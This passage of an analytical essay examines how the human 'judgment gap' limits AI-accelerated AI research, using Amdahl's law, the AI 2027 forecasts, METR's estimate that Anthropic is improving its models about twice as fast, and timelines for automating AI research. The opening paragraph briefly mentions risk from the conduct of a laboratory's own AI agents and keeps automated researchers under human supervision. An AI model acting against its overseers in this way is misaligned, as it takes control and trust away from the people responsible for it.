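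Both decisions changed what OpenAI's researchers could work on and how they used their computing power. A model with excellent taste could have helped predict the consequences, but the company still had to decide how much risk to accept, including risk from the conduct of its own agents. AI's absence from such decisions is therefore only weak evidence that it would make them badly. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI aims to build by March 2028 is also meant to work under human supervision.

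## How much the pace of progress depends on the judgment gap

People at the leading laboratories still choose the goals, while AI takes over more of the other work. How much the human part slows progress depends on how long it takes and on whether a laboratory runs short of people's time or computing power first. A simple calculation applies to each shortage.

### When some of the work stays human

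Amdahl's law is a formula from computer engineering for the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If people keep a share h of the work and AI does the rest k times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and people spend 5 of them deciding what to do. If AI does the remaining work ten times faster, that work takes 9.5 hours instead of 95. The whole project then takes 14.5 hours, a speed-up of 6.9 times. However fast AI becomes, the 5 human hours remain, so the speed-up can never exceed 20 times.

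| Share that stays human | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

The judgment gap limits the pace of progress more as AI gets faster at execution. If AI does its part of the work ten times faster than humans would, cutting the share of work left to humans from 5% to 1% makes the whole project only a third faster. If AI is a hundred times faster, the same cut triples the project's speed.

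People still review code as well as set direction. Anthropic found that human review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more of the company's code. If setting direction takes 5% of the original work and review takes another 5%, the maximum speedup falls from 20 times to 10. Anthropic now has Claude review proposed changes before they are merged. By the company's own analysis, this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. People had missed all of those bugs, so AI can take over some of the reviewing without being perfect at it.

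People do more of whatever kind of work becomes easier, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that a project always needs the same mix. A team that can build ten variants overnight doesn't need to think so hard about which one to build. Suppose coding is half the work and becomes eight times faster. Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of about 1.8. Economists often use the Cobb-Douglas formula, in which more of one input can partly make up for less of another. With equal weights, it gives √8, or about 2.8. The judgment gap therefore slows a laboratory less when trial and error can more easily replace thought.

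### When computing power runs out first

Trial and error needs experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory has for trying out ideas. Researchers are "constantly bumping up against limits on how many experiments they can run", according to *When Decades Become Days*, an essay on forecasts of very fast AI progress. In that situation a better formula is

progress = N × v

where N is the number of experiments and v is their average value.

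Suppose a laboratory has enough processors to run 40 experiments a week, but its engineers can build only 10. If AI makes the engineers ten times faster, they could build 100, but the processors can still run only 40. Progress would quadruple, and further gains in coding speed would add nothing. Choosing experiments that are worth 50% more on average would still increase progress by 50%.

AI can loosen this limit somewhat by writing more efficient code, making fewer mistakes that waste a run, and stopping hopeless experiments early. Laboratories can also use their growing revenue to buy more processors. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025.

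There is some evidence of both shortages at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one researcher told METR people used to be put off some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but with AI they try far more. So people's time limited at least some of the work. But Anthropic also reports an explosion of new ideas and tools, far more than it can pursue.

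A surplus of ideas makes judgment more valuable. A laboratory that has 100 ideas and can run 100 experiments doesn't need to choose among them. If it has 1,000 ideas and can still run only 100 experiments, the best 100 ideas are on average 1.75 standard deviations better than the average idea, assuming the ideas' values follow a bell curve. Someone who picks the better of two ideas 60% of the time would select 100 ideas that average 0.54 standard deviations above the mean, and someone who is right 77% of the time would select 100 that average 1.32. Easier execution creates the surplus of ideas, so it makes judgment more valuable even when it can't increase the number of experiments.

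### Taste in AI 2027 and the model that followed it

AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and then becomes superintelligent. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote it, treats coding and research taste as separate milestones. A superhuman coder can do the job of the best human coder in AI research, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. A superhuman AI researcher can do the whole job of the best human researcher, including choosing the experiments. In the scenario, an AI system in early 2027 is almost as good as the top experts at building experiments, but its research taste only matches that of a 25th-percentile scientist at the company that built it.

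AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimates how long it would take to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher. It gives a 15% chance that there is no gap between them. If there is a gap, people working without AI would need about four years to close it, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. But the forecast expects the superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress five times faster, which would shorten four years to about ten months. The prediction that research taste arrives soon after coding therefore depends heavily on a fivefold speed-up from AI that doesn't yet have the best taste.

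The fivefold figure is possible under Amdahl's law only if less than a fifth of the work stays at human speed. It is harder to reach under the fixed-compute formula, because a superhuman coder mostly increases the number of experiments that are ready to run.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* criticises the forecast along these lines. It points out that the estimate for the step from coder to researcher relies on educated guesses, such as that whatever worked for coding may work for research "with a bit of extra tinkering". The next step, to a superintelligent AI researcher, would take people about 19 years. To fit that into one year, progress would have to be 19 times faster on average, and a single slow activity that made up more than about 5% of the work would prevent that.

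Defenders of the scenario reply that its milestones already allow for bottlenecks, because a superhuman researcher must by definition beat people at every part of the job. That reading is fair, but it makes the timing less certain, because the date then depends on whichever skill AI learns last.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these separate estimates with a single set of equations, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025). In the model, AI first automates coding, then research taste, and then progress may speed up on its own. Research effort is the product of taste and the number of experiments, much as in the fixed-compute formula. An AI system's taste is measured in standard deviations above the typical human researcher, and each standard deviation multiplies the value of its experiments by the same factor. Each tenfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted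 for software efficiency) raises taste by the same amount. AI replaces the researchers it can outperform, beginning with the weakest, so a company's average taste improves slowly at first.

But the equations also assume that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. With computing power fixed and coding fully automated, progress speeds up only if AI's research taste improves enough to outweigh this growing difficulty. Suppose software that is ten times as efficient is twice as hard to improve further. If AI's better taste at that point makes each experiment 2.5 times as valuable, progress speeds up by a factor of 2.5 / 2 = 1.25, and the next round is faster still. If it makes each experiment only 1.5 times as valuable, progress slows to 0.75 of its earlier rate. Whether the forecast shows an explosion or a gradual slowdown therefore depends largely on how quickly taste is assumed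 to improve, and the experiments that could settle this have only just begun.

The December update also forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than AI 2027 did, partly because the group now expected smaller speed-ups before that point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the new equations for depending too much on how time horizons grow. One parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. METR's simpler model doesn't treat taste and coding as separate skills, so it has fewer numbers to guess but can't predict how fast AI would improve once its taste exceeds ours.

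### Does progress need much taste?

Anthropic argues that the gap in judgment may not slow AI development much. Paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart. Between them, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is already very good at this kind of work. The company thinks large-scale progress depends mainly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments people can run and how soon they see the results. Even if Claude never acquires good research judgment, people could spend most of their time setting direction, which is a few per cent of the work, while Claude does the rest.

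Anthropic concludes that this would give "compounding acceleration". Under Amdahl's law, the acceleration could be large but could not compound indefinitely. Better models would raise k, which would speed up the next round of research, but with humans still doing 5% of the work, the gains would shrink as the overall speed-up approached its limit of 20. A laboratory that did 20 years' research in one year would still transform the field.

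The argument also relies on incremental work requiring little judgment. The hundred or so ablations Hugging Face ran for SmolLM3 were all incremental, but the team still had to choose them, decide which small gains were real and predict which would hold at full scale. Seeing what breaks often requires interpretation, which the CRUX agents failed at.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who worked on the CRUX tests, has argued that output can grow without progress. In *Could AI slow science?* (2025), he and Sayash Kapoor point out that the number of scientific papers has grown enormously over the past century, while measures of scientific progress have stayed level or declined. More papers can even slow a field if researchers have no time to find the important ones. Similarly, an AI laboratory could run ten times as many experiments and learn little more.

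That is a strong objection to treating lines of code or numbers of experiments as evidence of faster progress. It is a weaker objection to evidence about the finished models, because a laboratory can test whether they have improved, while science as a whole has no agreed measure of progress.

Ramez Naam's 2014 essay *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* considers what happens if the effort needed to design a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. An AI system twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could then design a successor only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as that team. The successor would be less intelligent than its designer, so self-improvement would stop. The square is only an assumption, and an AI system can improve existing software in small steps instead of designing a mind from nothing. But even a laboratory with excellent AI researchers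 could slow down if each improvement became hard enough to find.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan added that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that outsiders have usually overestimated the number. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

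The two statements fit together, because laboratories need experiments to find better algorithms. They suggest that the fixed-compute formula describes a frontier laboratory better than Amdahl's law does, in which case choosing experiments well matters a lot. They don't show whether the algorithmic gains came from a few inspired ideas or from hundreds of small fixes. If the gains came mostly from small fixes, Anthropic could be right that great taste is rarely necessary, though moderately good taste would still be useful every day.

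### METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast progress can go while people still set the direction comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, and it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

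The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast AECI scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. METR could date unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them, so the trend didn't depend on launch dates.

| Estimate | Times faster than before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
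| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks produce a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic had also progressed fairly slowly before late 2025, which could make the later rise look larger. Not everyone on METR's team agreed with the overall estimate of about 2.

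The unreleased models make it much less plausible that there was a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. Mowshowitz notes that one can argue this from the public models alone. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Another possibility is that other developers haven't accelerated as much.

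METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, although other factors probably had a large influence in late 2025. One Anthropic employee thought hiring was the biggest factor, and the company's staff had no consensus on AI's share. If progress is 2 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast, so AI is multiplying the pace by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7.

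Readers can't check the 80% because, according to METR, Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. The benchmark trend has reasonable public support, but readers mostly have to trust METR about AI's contribution.

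In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research less than twofold. The unpublished version was less definite, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

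All of these figures concern well-specified tasks. Epoch AI, which found an earlier acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, warned that progress may have sped up less on tasks that are harder to verify. Judgment could still be improving at its old pace, but on TasteVal the best models' skill at choosing experiments has also improved much faster since December 2025, at least when they receive a reliable score.

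### What this implies if people still set direction

The pace of progress can double while people still make nearly all the choices that matter. METR reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". So far, AI has sped up progress mainly by helping people carry out research.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the overall pace of progress to infer how much faster people must be working. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Capabilities depend on both algorithms and training compute, so if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the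 two are equally important and experiment compute grows as before, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms.

Let F be the factor by which AI speeds up overall progress, and r the growth rate of training compute divided by the earlier growth rate of algorithms. Algorithms must then improve F + r(F − 1) times as fast, and the labour speed-up is

L = (F + r(F − 1))²

Values of r between 0.5 and 1 reproduce Cotra's 2.5 to 3. By Amdahl's law, at most 1/L of the work can still run at its old speed.

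| AI's effect on overall progress (F) | Labour speed-up needed (L) | Largest share of work still at the old speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.1 to 2.6 | 39% to 48% |
| 1.7 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 17% to 24% |
| 2 | 6.3 to 9 | 11% to 16% |
| 10 | 210 to 361 | 0.3% to 0.5% |

If AI's share of the acceleration is 80% in both cases, METR's central judgment gives a figure of 1.7 and its estimate for all developers gives 1.3. At 1.7, people could still be doing about a fifth of the original work without AI. That fifth could easily include choosing problems and interpreting results, so the judgment gap needn't have prevented any of the acceleration METR found.

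For a tenfold acceleration, people could do only a few thousandths of the work at the old speed. AI would have to take over nearly all the judgment as well, unless experiment compute grew much faster or AI made human decision-making far quicker.

The equal weights are a guess, and changing them changes the table a lot. The calculation also treats AI's whole contribution as faster labour. If AI helps people choose better experiments, the same number of experiments produces more progress, so people needn't be working as fast as the table implies. METR's public evidence doesn't separate the effect of faster labour from that of better experiments.

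Cotra thinks the labour speed-up must now be even larger, maybe tenfold, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and AI has to help ever more just to maintain the pace. Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure in informal Slack polls in October, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions, METR treats the polls as very loose evidence, and people are poor judges of their own speed.

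Cotra uses "tenfold speed-up" to mean that researchers do everything ten times faster, including thinking and talking. A speed-up that large is hard to believe if researchers still hold meetings and set priorities at an ordinary human pace. Either those activities took up less than a tenth of the original work, AI has made them much faster too, or the true speed-up is less than tenfold.

### Forecasts of when the gap will close

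If the acceleration builds on itself, progress could soon be much faster. Cotra notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. Other forecasts put similar milestones between 2027 and 2040.

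| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Todd | Nearly full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausibly end of 2027 |
| Patel | AI matches the best human AI researchers | Within a couple of years of November 2026 |
| METR's simpler model | 99% of AI R&D automated | About 2032 |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) |

Benjamin Todd got his date, which Mowshowitz quotes, by extending the trend in Anthropic's automation index. The index probably measures execution better than judgment, so it could reach 95% while the remaining 5% still determines the pace of progress.

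METR's forecast of 2032 dates from February, nine months before its assessment of Anthropic. The new evidence probably favours an earlier date. It also weakens one reason the AI Futures Project moved its forecast three to five years later: it had come to expect a smaller speedup in research before AI fully automated coding. Mowshowitz puts the acceleration several months ahead of the original AI 2027 timeline.

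On 13 November, Dwarkesh Patel changed an earlier forecast and now expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. That progress shows how fast AI can go from useful to better than the best people in a field with clear answers. It is weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose research directions, because mathematicians mostly gave AI problems that people had already identified as important.

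Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated the question on Patel's podcast on 27 November, expects a longer wait, with a median of 2040 for full automation. Full automation could come well after AI matches people at AI research, so this estimate doesn't directly contradict Patel's date. People who think that experiment compute is the main limit, or that each advance makes the next much harder, have good reason to expect a date closer to Erdil's, while those who think that taste improves along with everything else will expect one closer to Patel's. Erdil still gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.
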